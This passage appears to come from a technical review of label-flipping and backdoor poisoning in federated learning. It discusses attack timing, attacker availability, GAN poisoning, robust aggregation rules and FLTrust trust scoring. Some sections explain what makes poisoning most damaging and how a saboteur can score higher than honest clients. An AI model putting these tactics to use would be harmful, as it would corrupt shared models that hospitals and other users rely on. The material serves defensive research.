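Tolpegin and colleagues used 50 clients, with 5 taking part in each of 200 rounds. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided the images among the clients at random, so every client had a similar mix of classes. In each round, the clients taking part made one pass through their data, and the server took a plain average of the results. The researchers ran every setting ten times, with different malicious clients each time.

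They measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the model recognises. The table shows the drop in the source class's recall, in percentage points, for four of the six pairs they tried. The second column comes from the same calculation as above.

| Malicious clients | Rounds with a malicious majority | Dog → cat | Airplane → bird | Automobile → truck | Coat → shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
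| 2% | 0% | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 0% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 7.9 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 25.4 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 29.2 |
| 30% | 15% | 49.5 | 48.3 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| 40% | 31% | 69.2 | 73.0 | 49.2 | 37.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 69.2 | 70.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |

One malicious client in 50 had almost no effect. In one of the pairs not shown, recall rose by a point, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. With 10% malicious clients, recall fell by 2 to 16 points across all six pairs. With 40%, recall for dogs fell to zero.

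The threshold alone would not predict such losses, because fewer than half of the dogs had false labels. Malicious majorities explain part of the damage, and recall on CIFAR-10 falls fastest where they become common. But when 10% of clients are malicious, they form a majority in only about one round out of 200, so a minority must also be able to do harm. Ambiguous images are one likely reason. Another is that false labels produce large gradients once the model has learned the true ones, so even one malicious client in a round of five can shift the average substantially.

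Ambiguity between classes does not fully explain which ones an attack harms most, though. Without an attack, the model mistook 200 test dogs for cats but only 16 airplanes for birds. Yet of the three CIFAR-10 pairs, dogs had the largest losses at only two of the seven attack sizes, while airplanes had the largest at four. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that an attacker may find it hard to work out which pair of classes is most vulnerable. A defender deciding which classes to watch may have the same difficulty.

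### Why overall accuracy hides the harm

When 40% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell from about 69% to 0, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so the drop in recall alone should have lowered accuracy by about 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the model must have improved on other classes, probably cats, because a model that never predicts "dog" cannot mistake a cat for one.

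The researchers saw the same pattern in a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs with 10% malicious clients. Recall for the source class fell by a little over 6 points in all three pairs, while recall for the target class rose by between 1.6 and 3 points. The other eight classes changed by no more than 0.34 points.

Flipped labels in one class are harder to detect from overall accuracy when the model has many classes. If a model distinguishes 100 equally common classes, an attacker who makes it misclassify every example of one class lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is easy to attribute to chance. Measuring recall for each class would reveal the damage, provided the server has enough correctly labelled test images of every class. It may have the fewest for the rare disease that most needs monitoring.

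Label flipping is hard to hide when there are only two classes. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, had two clients learn to tell harmless network traffic from malicious traffic, and flipped labels in both directions at one of them. They considered the attack a failure because accuracy fell from about 90% to about 10%, which anyone would notice. They also report an accuracy of about 4% after flipping 1% of the labels, which is hard to believe. A two-class model that is wrong 96% of the time has learned the distinction very well but has the answers reversed, and so few false labels should not be able to do that. The basic point is sound even without this result, since ruining one of two equally common classes can eliminate half of all correct answers.

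### Early and late attacks

The damage also depends on when the attackers take part. Tolpegin and colleagues compared attacks that stopped at round 75 with attacks that began then. The early attacks lowered recall while they lasted, but the model soon recovered, and by the end of training it was about as good as if nobody had attacked. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

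Late attacks left the model less time to recover. In the CIFAR-10 example, recall for the source class ended up about 10% lower than without an attack. Recall could also drop by 40 to 60 points from one round to the next when the server selected three or four more malicious clients, and it could rise by as much when the number fell again.

The attack's effect therefore depends heavily on who takes part in the final round. On CIFAR-10, recall for the source class was on average 12 points lower when at least one malicious client took part in that round than when none did, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 24 points lower. If 10% of the clients are malicious, the chance of drawing at least one of them in the final round is about 42%, so two federations under the same attack could easily release models of very different quality.

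Wei and colleagues report similar results on CIFAR-10, with automobiles as the source class and 10% of clients malicious. When the attackers were active only in the first 120 of 200 rounds, later training on clean data corrected the damage. When they were active only in the last 60 rounds, the released model was worse at recognising automobiles. Ling Liu of Georgia Tech worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

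Wei and colleagues attribute the recovery to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something else. Forgetting is normally a weakness, but here it erases the effects of the attack. They also found that honest updates shrank towards zero as the model improved, whereas poisoned ones stayed large, which gave the attackers more influence late in training.

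The two studies differ on how long the damage lasts. Tolpegin and colleagues saw recall return to normal quickly once the server drew fewer malicious clients. Wei and colleagues found that the effect could last for 30 to 50 rounds and that honest clients were fairly weak at repairing the model. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues' attackers supplied most of the updates for a long stretch, while Tolpegin and colleagues' attackers were drawn at random and only occasionally formed a majority. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Wei and colleagues add that an attack usually takes several rounds to work, so an attacker who starts too near the end of training will also achieve little.

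### Turning up more often

Tolpegin and colleagues also simulated an attacker whose devices stay online when few honest ones do. They raised α, the probability that a malicious client fills any given place in a round, to between 0.6 and 0.9 from round 75 onwards.

With 5 malicious clients out of 50, a random draw gives the attackers a majority in about 0.5% of rounds. That share rises to 68% if α is 0.6 and 99% if α is 0.9. A tenth of the clients can therefore hold a majority in almost every round by being available at the right times. In these experiments, recall for the source class could fall by more than 20 points, and the loss was largest at the highest α. These losses are averages of only three runs per setting.

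Availability made little difference when fewer than 10% of the clients were malicious. An attacker with two clients can fill only two of the five places in each round, however often those clients are online. The same limit would apply to an attacker who controls a few dozen phones in a system that uses thousands per round.

### Flipped labels in image generators

The experiments so far involved classifiers. Flipped labels affect image generators differently, because these models do not simply pick the most probable answer.

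Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied generators that produce an image of whatever class the user requests. A conditional GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator, which makes an image for a given label, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones with that label. If malicious clients label their cat images as dogs, the discriminator will classify some cat images as real dog images, and the generator will learn to make cats when given the label "dog".

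If all classes are equally common and malicious clients relabel every source-class example, the false share of the target class is:

β = αr / (1 + αr)

In this formula, α is the share of malicious clients, and r is the number of times they count each relabelled example. If 10 out of 50 clients relabel all their cats and count them once, β is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. A classifier trained on these data would still recognise clear pictures of cats, because only 20% of the cats have false labels. An ideal generator, however, would produce a cat for one in six requests for a dog, and even a smaller share of false labels would do some harm.

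Shah and Ghosh trained such generators with 50 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. In the table, 10 of the 50 clients are malicious and count each relabelled example five times, so β is one half.

| Dataset | All classes, no attack | All classes, attack | Target class, no attack | Target class, attack |
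|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 28.4 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 56.1 |
| MNIST | 9.1 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 58.4 | 98.7 |

The overall score hardly changes, as with classifiers, but the target class gets much worse because the false examples end up there. At the highest strength tested, with β at 0.83, the CIFAR-10 score for the target class reached 149.2, but by then all 50 clients were malicious.

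Shah and Ghosh also claim that the attack is hard to detect even in the target class. In their theory, the harm grows in proportion to β, while the difference between poisoned and clean images of the target class grows with β², so it stays small while β is small. Their measurements do not fit this theory well. On FEMNIST with r = 1, the difference was 0.4 without an attack, 39.9 with 5 malicious clients and 82.1 with 50. Between 5 and 50 malicious clients, β² increases about thirtyfold, but the difference only doubled. Nearly half of the total increase came with the first five. Part of the increase may be ordinary variation between training runs, because ten malicious clients produced a smaller difference than five.

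They also argue that a defender would have to monitor every pair of source and target classes. But their results suggest that one quality score per class would reveal the problem, so a defender would track ten scores for CIFAR-10 instead of ninety pairs. The server would still need real, correctly labelled images of each class for the comparison, and in many federations it has few or none.

### Backdoors and clean-label poisoning

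Label flipping makes the model fail on ordinary images of one class, while a backdoor makes it fail only on inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The attacker adds the trigger to some of their own training examples and gives them the label they want the model to produce. Nguyen and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect than flipped labels because the model behaves almost normally on inputs without the trigger. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker subtly alters the images but not the labels, so that the model learns to rely on features that do not belong to the class. Someone who checks the labels against the images may find nothing wrong.

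The one-half threshold offers no protection against a backdoor. Honest clients hold many correctly labelled circles, which outnumber the false ones, but they have no pictures with the trigger. When Perifanis and Pavlidis put a trigger in 6.8% of all training examples in their sketch experiment, the model misclassified 21.9% of test images that contained it, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Relabelling 21.4% of the circles, by comparison, had no effect.

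## Combining updates so that bad ones count for less

A server that cannot inspect its clients' data can still control how it combines their updates. Under federated averaging, a client that sends a large enough update can push the global model anywhere. Robust aggregation rules limit how far an extreme update can move the model.

Researchers designed most of these rules for Byzantine clients, which may send anything. A client with wrong labels is a milder problem because it trains normally on the data it has. The rules can help against such clients too, but the plain mean sometimes does better when honest clients hold very different data.

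### The main rules

Suppose n clients send updates and the server's operator wants to withstand f bad ones, but usually has to guess f. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) defines most of the common rules for combining updates side by side.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one. This works if most clients are honest and their values lie close together, because the middle value is then close to the mean of the honest values.

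The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. The server drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the other n − 2f, assuming that false values lie at the extremes. It does this in every round, even when no one is attacking.

Krum compares whole updates. For each one, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest total as the result and discards the rest. Multi-Krum discards fewer updates by averaging those with the lowest totals, usually n − f of them. Both rules depend on honest updates being close together and need at least 2f + 3 clients.

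FABA makes the same assumption. The server takes the mean of all updates, drops the update farthest from it, and repeats this with the remaining updates until it has dropped f updates.

Norm bounding drops nothing. The server shortens any update that is longer than a limit τ, on the assumption that harmful updates are long. Centred clipping does the same but measures from a reference point v, such as the previous round's result:

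v(new) = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ − v‖)

Here Δᵢ is client i's update and ‖Δᵢ − v‖ is its distance from v. An update within τ of v counts in full. If an update is 10τ from v, the server scales its difference from v down to a tenth.

According to *Fairis* (2026), Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that malicious updates are statistical outliers. An attacker can break this assumption. In fairness poisoning, he makes the model unfair while keeping its accuracy normal, and his updates look like everyone else's. Malkani describes another attack, "A Little Is Enough", in which the attacker moves each parameter so slightly from the honest mean that the shift passes for ordinary variation.

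*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that such small shifts add up over many rounds. To counter this, clients usually send a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum, which reduces random variation among honest updates. But momentum cannot remove the differences that come from the clients' data.

### One unusual hospital and one false update

Suppose four honest hospitals send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for one parameter, the last from a hospital with rare cases. If all four count equally, the server should arrive at the honest mean, 1.5. A fifth, poisoned client sends either −100 (a crude attack) or 0.2 (a mild one). In the table, f is 1 and the limit for norm bounding is 2.

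| Rule | Result if the fifth client sends −100 | Result if it sends 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −18.8 | 1.24 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| FABA | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Norm bounding | 0.6 | 1.04 |

The crude attack ruins the plain mean, and every other rule does far better. Under the mild attack, the plain mean is closer to 1.5 than the result of any other rule. The rare hospital's update has as little effect on the median as −100 does. Multi-Krum and FABA do even worse because they drop the wrong client. In Multi-Krum's calculation, the honest 3.0 has a total of 7.61 and the false 0.2 has only 1.13.

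This result depends on the rare hospital. Without it, the honest mean would be 1.0, and the false value of 0.2 would lower the plain mean to 0.8 but the median only to 0.95.

No rule that uses only the five numbers can solve this problem. The right answer is 1.5 if 0.2 is false, but 0.8 if 0.2 is honest and 3.0 is false. The server receives the same numbers in both cases and computes the same result, so it must be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of them. To do better, it needs other information, such as a set of clean examples (the basis of many trust scores) or an explanation from the hospital.

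*ProDiGy* (2025) makes the same point about gradients from clients with heterogeneous data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tested three of the rules on MNIST with 20 clients, five of which relabelled their 5s as 8s. In one setting, all clients had the same mix of digits. In the other, the clients were split into four groups of five, with 90% of each client's data coming from its group's digits, and the five attackers formed one of the groups.

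| Rule | Accuracy, same mix | Accuracy, different mixes | 5s | 8s | 9s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 84.4% | 65.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 85.2% | 65.7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.5% | 67.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

The last three columns give the accuracy for individual digits when the clients had different mixes. With the same mix, all three rules did about as well as federated averaging without an attack (84.5%). With different mixes, they also failed on the 9s, which nobody had relabelled. Li and colleagues attribute this to Krum and the median relying on one client's update or value at a time, so that the model loses classes the chosen clients rarely have. This is plausible, but the test included neither the plain mean nor an attack-free run with different mixes, so some of the loss may come from the uneven data rather than from the rules.

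### Looking for clusters

Relabelling one class changes only a small part of a large update, so it may barely affect the distance between whole updates. Clustering methods instead compare the part of each update where the change should be largest.

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed such a method alongside their attack:

1. The server picks a class that it suspects someone is attacking.
2. From each client's update, it takes only the parameters that feed the output for that class.
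3. It collects these over many rounds and puts them on a common scale.
4. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces each update to two numbers.
5. The server plots the results and looks for a separate group.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only one client in 50 was malicious. The clusters stayed apart over 190 rounds, although honest updates change a lot during training. The server needs no clean examples to use this method. If it doesn't know which class to suspect, it can repeat the procedure for every class.

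All the clients had similar data, though, which makes separation much easier. A hospital that treats an unusual form of a disease might also form its own cluster for that disease. The procedure ends with a plot, so someone still has to decide which group is malicious.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) give a reason for looking at the output layer. As with honest mistakes, the gradient with respect to the class scores is p − y, the model's probabilities minus the label. When an attacker labels dogs as cats, his gradient for those two scores points the opposite way from an honest client's and stays large during training. For all other classes, attackers and honest clients train toward the same labels, so the differences between their gradients shrink as the model improves.

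The method now known as LFighter automatically picks out the parameters for the likely source and target classes. It then sorts the clients into clusters and discards the cluster that looks malicious, usually the smaller and denser one. Attackers who flip the same labels send similar updates, which makes their cluster dense.

Jebreel and colleagues report that the method works with up to 50% attackers and regardless of how the data are distributed. But according to their analysis, attackers can normally make up at most half of the clients that hold the source class. If each client holds only one class, there must be fewer attackers than clients with the target class. Later experiments by other researchers only partly support the claim about data distribution.

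### Why the plain mean can be the better choice

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turned the lesson of the mild attack into a theorem. They use three quantities:

- δ (delta) is the share of clients with poisoned labels.
- ξ (xi) is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It measures how much honest clients differ.
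- A is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It measures how much harm a poisoned client can do.

A Byzantine client can make A arbitrarily large, but a client whose only fault is wrong labels cannot, because each entry of p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label, lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label is. In softmax regression, a one-layer classifier, the norm of the gradient for one example is at most twice the norm of the input vector.

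The argument for the plain mean is short. Let g be the average honest gradient and b the average poisoned one. The mean of all gradients is

(1 − δ) · g + δ · b = g + δ · (b − g)

The distance from b to g is at most A, so the mean misses g by at most δA. The theorem measures error by a squared gradient, so the error that remains after long training is of order δ²A². ("Of order" means up to a constant factor.)

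Peng and colleagues assume that a robust rule's result misses g by at most ρ (rho) times the distance from g to the farthest honest update, which gives an error of order ρ²ξ². This error doesn't depend on A, so these rules can withstand arbitrary updates. However, it grows with ξ, so the guarantee gets worse as honest clients differ more, even if the attack is mild.

Peng and colleagues prove that ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. Like the example of the five numbers above, the proof uses one set of updates that has two possible explanations. By a similar argument, any rule that ignores the clients' identities has a worst-case error of at least order δ² · min(A², ξ²).

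The comparison therefore depends on whether A is larger than ξ. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, their gradients differ about as much as wrong labels can make them differ, so A and ξ are of the same order. The table shows the errors for this case as multiples of ξ².

| Rule | Order of the error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 times |
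| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 | 36 times |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 times |
| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 | 441 times |
| Lower bound | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 times |

The plain mean matches the lower bound at every δ, so it is order-optimal, meaning no other rule of this kind can beat it by more than a constant factor. The trimmed mean and FABA are nearly as good when few clients are poisoned, but their guarantees fail as δ approaches one half and one third, respectively. Centred clipping's bound grows the slowest, but it starts ten times as high as the mean's and is still more than three times as high at δ = 0.3.

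These numbers compare rates of growth and do not predict accuracy. They leave out constants from the proofs, some of which are large. The extra factor is 24 for centred clipping, 4 for FABA, and, for the trimmed mean, 9 times the number of honest clients or parameters, whichever is smaller. Except for the lower bound, the formulas are upper limits, so a rule may do much better in practice. FABA's 9 at δ = 0.3 means that the theorem guarantees very little there, but FABA may still work.

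The theorem also applies to honest mistakes, because the proof does not depend on why the labels are wrong. The result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that robust rules mostly did no better than federated averaging against unintended label noise.

### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested the theorem with ten clients, one of which had false labels. In one version of the attack, this client changed each label b to 9 − b, so a 2 was labelled as a 7. In another, it gave each example the label with the lowest probability under the current model. The clients' data were similar, mildly different or, with only one class per client, completely different.

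With softmax regression on MNIST, when clients had similar data, the plain mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules, which all came close to the accuracy without an attack. When the clients' data differed mildly, FABA and LFighter did best. The plain mean did best only when each client had its own class, and even then it was less accurate than without an attack. Results were much the same for small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, except that the mean also did well when clients had similar data. With two or three of the ten clients poisoned, the mean still generally did best when each client had its own class.

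That setting favors the plain mean, however. The poisoned client holds all the examples of its class, so every label for that class is false and the model can't learn it correctly under any rule. The client's examples also don't contradict anyone else's. With the mean, the model may fail on this one class and still learn the other nine, while a robust rule may also discard honest clients whose classes nobody else has.

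More informative is a series of tests with a small network on MNIST, in which the researchers varied both the differences between clients and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. A parameter β controls the differences, and a smaller β makes the clients more different. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| β | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
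|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

At β = 5, the choice of rule makes little difference. At β = 0.1, the plain mean loses almost 11 points when a client flips all its labels, while LFighter and FABA prevent the loss completely. The data are already very uneven at β = 0.1, so this result is a substantial exception to the claim in the paper's title. At β = 0.01, the plain mean is best at every attack strength.

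The rows without an attack show that these defenses can reduce accuracy even when every label is correct. At β = 0.01, the trimmed mean loses more than 14 points, and LFighter and FABA each lose almost 8. The trimmed mean's accuracy of 80.1% is lower than the 85.1% that the plain mean achieves under the full attack. Jebreel and colleagues' claim that their method works regardless of the data distribution therefore holds at β = 0.1 under the full attack, but not in the most extreme case.

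### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers clients that follow the training procedure but have false labels, not a client that sends −100. If wrong labels are the main expected problem, the server could use the plain mean and guard against extreme updates with a high limit on each update's norm. In the five-client example, a limit of 4 would leave the result of the mild attack at 1.24 and change that of the crude attack from −18.8 to 0.4.

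The theorem also limits only the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, and a model can have a low average loss while it fails on one class or at one hospital. Peng and colleagues report overall accuracy, which hides the kind of harm that targeted label flipping causes. Their attacks changed the labels of every class the poisoned client had, so their experiments don't show what happens when several attackers together relabel a single source class.

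The theorem also differs from ordinary federated averaging by assuming that all clients have the same number of examples, take part in every round and send an update after each training step. A phone trains for many steps between uploads, which may let its parameters drift much further.

The advantage of the plain mean depends on strong heterogeneity. Peng and colleagues recommend it when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the harm from false labels (A) is comparable to the differences between honest clients (ξ). This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because measuring ξ and A requires knowing which clients are honest, and the server can observe only the spread of all the updates together.

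*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also supports the distinction between false data and arbitrary updates. It studies stability, or how little a trained model changes when one training example changes. A stable model tends to do well on new data. The paper proves tighter stability guarantees for data poisoning than for Byzantine clients, because a poisoned gradient still has to come from the loss function.

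Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the theorem to networks without a server, in which each device combines its model with those of its neighbours. How well a robust rule works there depends on the share of poisoned devices in each neighbourhood. If a device has two neighbours and one is poisoned, a third of the models it combines are bad, even if only a tenth of the devices in the whole network are poisoned. FABA's guarantee breaks down at exactly one third.

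A weighted mean avoids this problem if the weights give every device the same total influence. In a test with ten devices, one class per device and one poisoned device, the weighted mean did about equally well in two differently shaped networks. In one of them, five robust rules did much worse than the weighted mean. This evidence is useful, but it comes largely from the same researchers and again uses the most extreme split of MNIST.

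### What it costs to exclude the wrong client

Malkani, a master's student in Rome, tested the rules in 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets with real differences between hospitals or regions. The heart disease data come from four hospitals, the breast cancer data from six regions and the skin images from six centres.

In a federation of four hospitals, Krum cannot withstand one bad client, because it needs at least five clients to do so. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the four values and averages the middle two, so it is identical to the median. If two of the four hospitals are bad, none of the robust rules works.

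To measure the effect of losing a hospital, Malkani compared each attack with a run in which the same hospital did not take part. When the largest hospital attacked, rules that ignore hospital size mostly limited the damage from the attack itself. On the skin images, the attack caused a loss of 2.3 to 3.8 points, while the absence of the hospital's honest data caused a loss of 7.5 to 10.4 points. On the heart data, the attack caused a loss of no more than 2.6 points, and the absence caused a loss of 15.0 to 19.1.

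A false alarm could also harm the model. If a rule mistakenly excluded the largest heart hospital, the model could lose 15 points or more, which may well be worse than the damage from a mild attack.

Weighting hospitals by size reduces the risk of ignoring a large one but can give one hospital too much control. One centre has 53.4% of the skin images. In a weighted median, a client with more than half of the weight always determines the result, so the other five centres have no effect on it. When that centre attacked, the weighted rules lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack itself.

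The excluded client may be large or small. On the heart data, the unweighted rules gave the least influence to the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. On the other two datasets, the median-type rules and centred clipping tended to penalise larger institutions, because their updates were more unusual. A consortium that protects only its small members may therefore miss some of those the rules penalise.

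*FUSE* (2026) counts wrongful exclusions among the fifth of honest updates with the highest losses, which come from the clients the model serves worst. A filter based on update length rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of these updates, and 91.7% under the worst attack, while it caught 61.1% to 68.6% of the malicious ones. The federation used a fairness method that gives clients with high losses more influence, so the filter was rejecting updates from the clients the method was meant to help.

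Rates like these look worse when attackers are rare. Suppose 2 of 50 hospitals are poisoned and 10 honest ones have unusually high losses. A filter that rejects 30% of those honest hospitals and 65% of the poisoned ones will exclude, on average, 3 honest hospitals and 1.3 poisoned ones, plus any it rejects from the other 38.

The filter proposed in *FUSE* rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates and caught at least 85.7% of the malicious ones. These are its developers' own results, but they suggest that some of the wrongful exclusion of honest updates is avoidable.

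Other researchers try to make unusual clients stand out less. In bucketing, which *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* describes, the server first averages the updates in small groups and then applies a robust rule to the group averages. If the hospital that sent 3.0 shares a group with the one that sent 1.0, their average of 2.0 is less unusual. But a poisoned update corrupts its group's average, so there must be more than twice as many groups as bad clients. Malkani points out that this is impossible with four hospitals, and that six hospitals with one attacker form only three groups.

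In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) propose a rule meant to be less biased than centred clipping. An update within a cutoff counts as it would in the mean, and an update beyond it has no influence. They report better results than competing rules on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, an honest client whose update falls beyond the cutoff would lose even the limited influence it keeps under clipping.

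In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) question whether clients with very different data should share a whole model. In their method, the clients jointly train only the layers that turn an input into features, and the server combines their updates to these layers with a robust rule. Each client then trains its own final layer, which turns the features into predictions. In their theory, honest clients' updates to the shared layers become more alike as training goes on and as each client has more data, so the robust rule is less likely to mistake an unusual client for a malicious one. A hospital with rare cases could also keep a final layer that fits its own patients, but if its labels are wrong, other clients' data won't correct that layer.

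## Scoring how far each client can be trusted

In the five-client example, no rule could distinguish the hospital with rare cases from the poisoned client by their updates alone. A server can get more information by training on its own clean examples, tracking each client's behaviour over many rounds, or asking clients to test the global model on their data. Many defences turn this information into a trust score.

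### Comparing clients with a clean dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small, clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. It has 100 examples by default. Each round works as follows:

1. The clients train the current global model on their own data, and the server trains it on the root dataset.
2. The server measures the angle between each client's update and its own. The client's trust score is the cosine of this angle, or zero if the cosine is negative.
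3. The server stretches or shrinks each client's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the resulting updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As a formula:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

Here gᵢ is client i's update, g₀ is the server's own update, θᵢ is the angle between them, and g is the change to the global model.

Suppose three clients send updates at angles of 0, 60 and 100 degrees to the server's update. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so their weights are two-thirds, one-third and zero. The third client has no influence, however long its update is. The weights also don't depend on how many examples a client claims to have, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating that number.

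Without the zero in step 2, the third client would have a negative weight, and the server would add its update in reverse. When Cao and colleagues left this step out in a test on MNIST, the model was wrong 28% of the time without an attack and 90% of the time under label flipping. With the step, it was wrong 5% of the time in both cases.

Most of their tests had 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, with moderately heterogeneous data. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients reversed the order of the classes, so that in MNIST a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8, and so on. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions.

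| Dataset | Plain mean, no attack | Plain mean, attack | Median, attack | FLTrust, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 14 | 21 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 21 | 45 | 18 |
| Activity data from phones | 3 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| Tissue images | 10 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

FLTrust beat the plain mean by 13 points on the phone data, but by only 1 to 3 points on three of the other datasets and not at all on the tissue images. It helped much more against model poisoning. Under one such attack on CIFAR-10, 81% of predictions were wrong with the plain mean and 20% with FLTrust.

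Unlike the robust aggregation rules, FLTrust also doesn't need most clients to be honest. On MNIST, it withstood several attacks when up to 90% of clients were malicious. The clients' data still matter, because a model trained only on the 100 root examples was wrong 21% of the time.

### Who labels the clean set

Cao and colleagues suggest that a company could ask employees or hired workers to produce the root dataset, and note that Google has had its employees type with Gboard for this purpose. But Google's employees probably don't write like the average phone owner. A group of hospitals might ask doctors at one member hospital, but those doctors' judgments on borderline cases would then become the standard for all the hospitals.

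A small root dataset can leave out rare cases. If one patient in 200 has a certain disease, a random sample of 100 patients has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of including nobody with it. The server's update would then contain nothing about how to recognise the disease, and a hospital that specialises in it could get a low score.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with root datasets in which one class was increasingly overrepresented. On CIFAR-10 under label flipping, the error rate was 18% with a balanced set, 20% when one class made up 40% of the set, and 24% when it made up 60%. At 80%, the model was wrong 90% of the time, even without an attack. FLTrust therefore tolerates a fair amount of imbalance, but the overall error rate can be low even when a model fails on one rare disease.

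The root labels also have to be correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset. An honest labeling mistake could do similar harm, since clients with the right labels would score lower for disagreeing with the server. FLTrust has a mathematical guarantee for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the hospital with unusual patients.

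### How a saboteur can outscore a specialist

This kind of trust score measures how closely a client's update matches the server's, which can be very different from whether the client's labels are correct. As a simplified example with ten classes, suppose the server's update is the sum of ten equally long parts, one for each class, all at right angles to each other.

Suppose a server weights clients in proportion to the cosine similarity between their updates and its own. A malicious client has examples of all ten classes and flips the labels of one. Nine parts of its update match the server's and the tenth points the opposite way, so the cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. An honest client with correct labels but only one class matches one part of the server's update and lacks the other nine. Its cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the malicious client gets about two and a half times its weight.

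In a real network, the parts that handle different classes overlap, and few clients have examples from only one class. In most of Cao and colleagues' tests, about half of a client's examples came from one class, and FLTrust performed well. But their label-flipping attack changed every label, which should lower a client's score much more than changing the labels of one class.

An attacker can also design updates to get a good score. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) reports weaknesses in several common similarity measures, including cosine similarity. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attack optimised to defeat it, assuming the attacker knew everything about the training, including the server's own update. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack raised the error rate by at most 3 points on any dataset they tested. They concede that stronger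 attacks may exist.

### A separate reference for each group

One root dataset may not represent every client. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) addresses this by placing intermediate servers, called fog nodes, between the clients and the main server. Each node runs FLTrust for a group of similar clients, using that group's own root dataset, and the main server combines the results.

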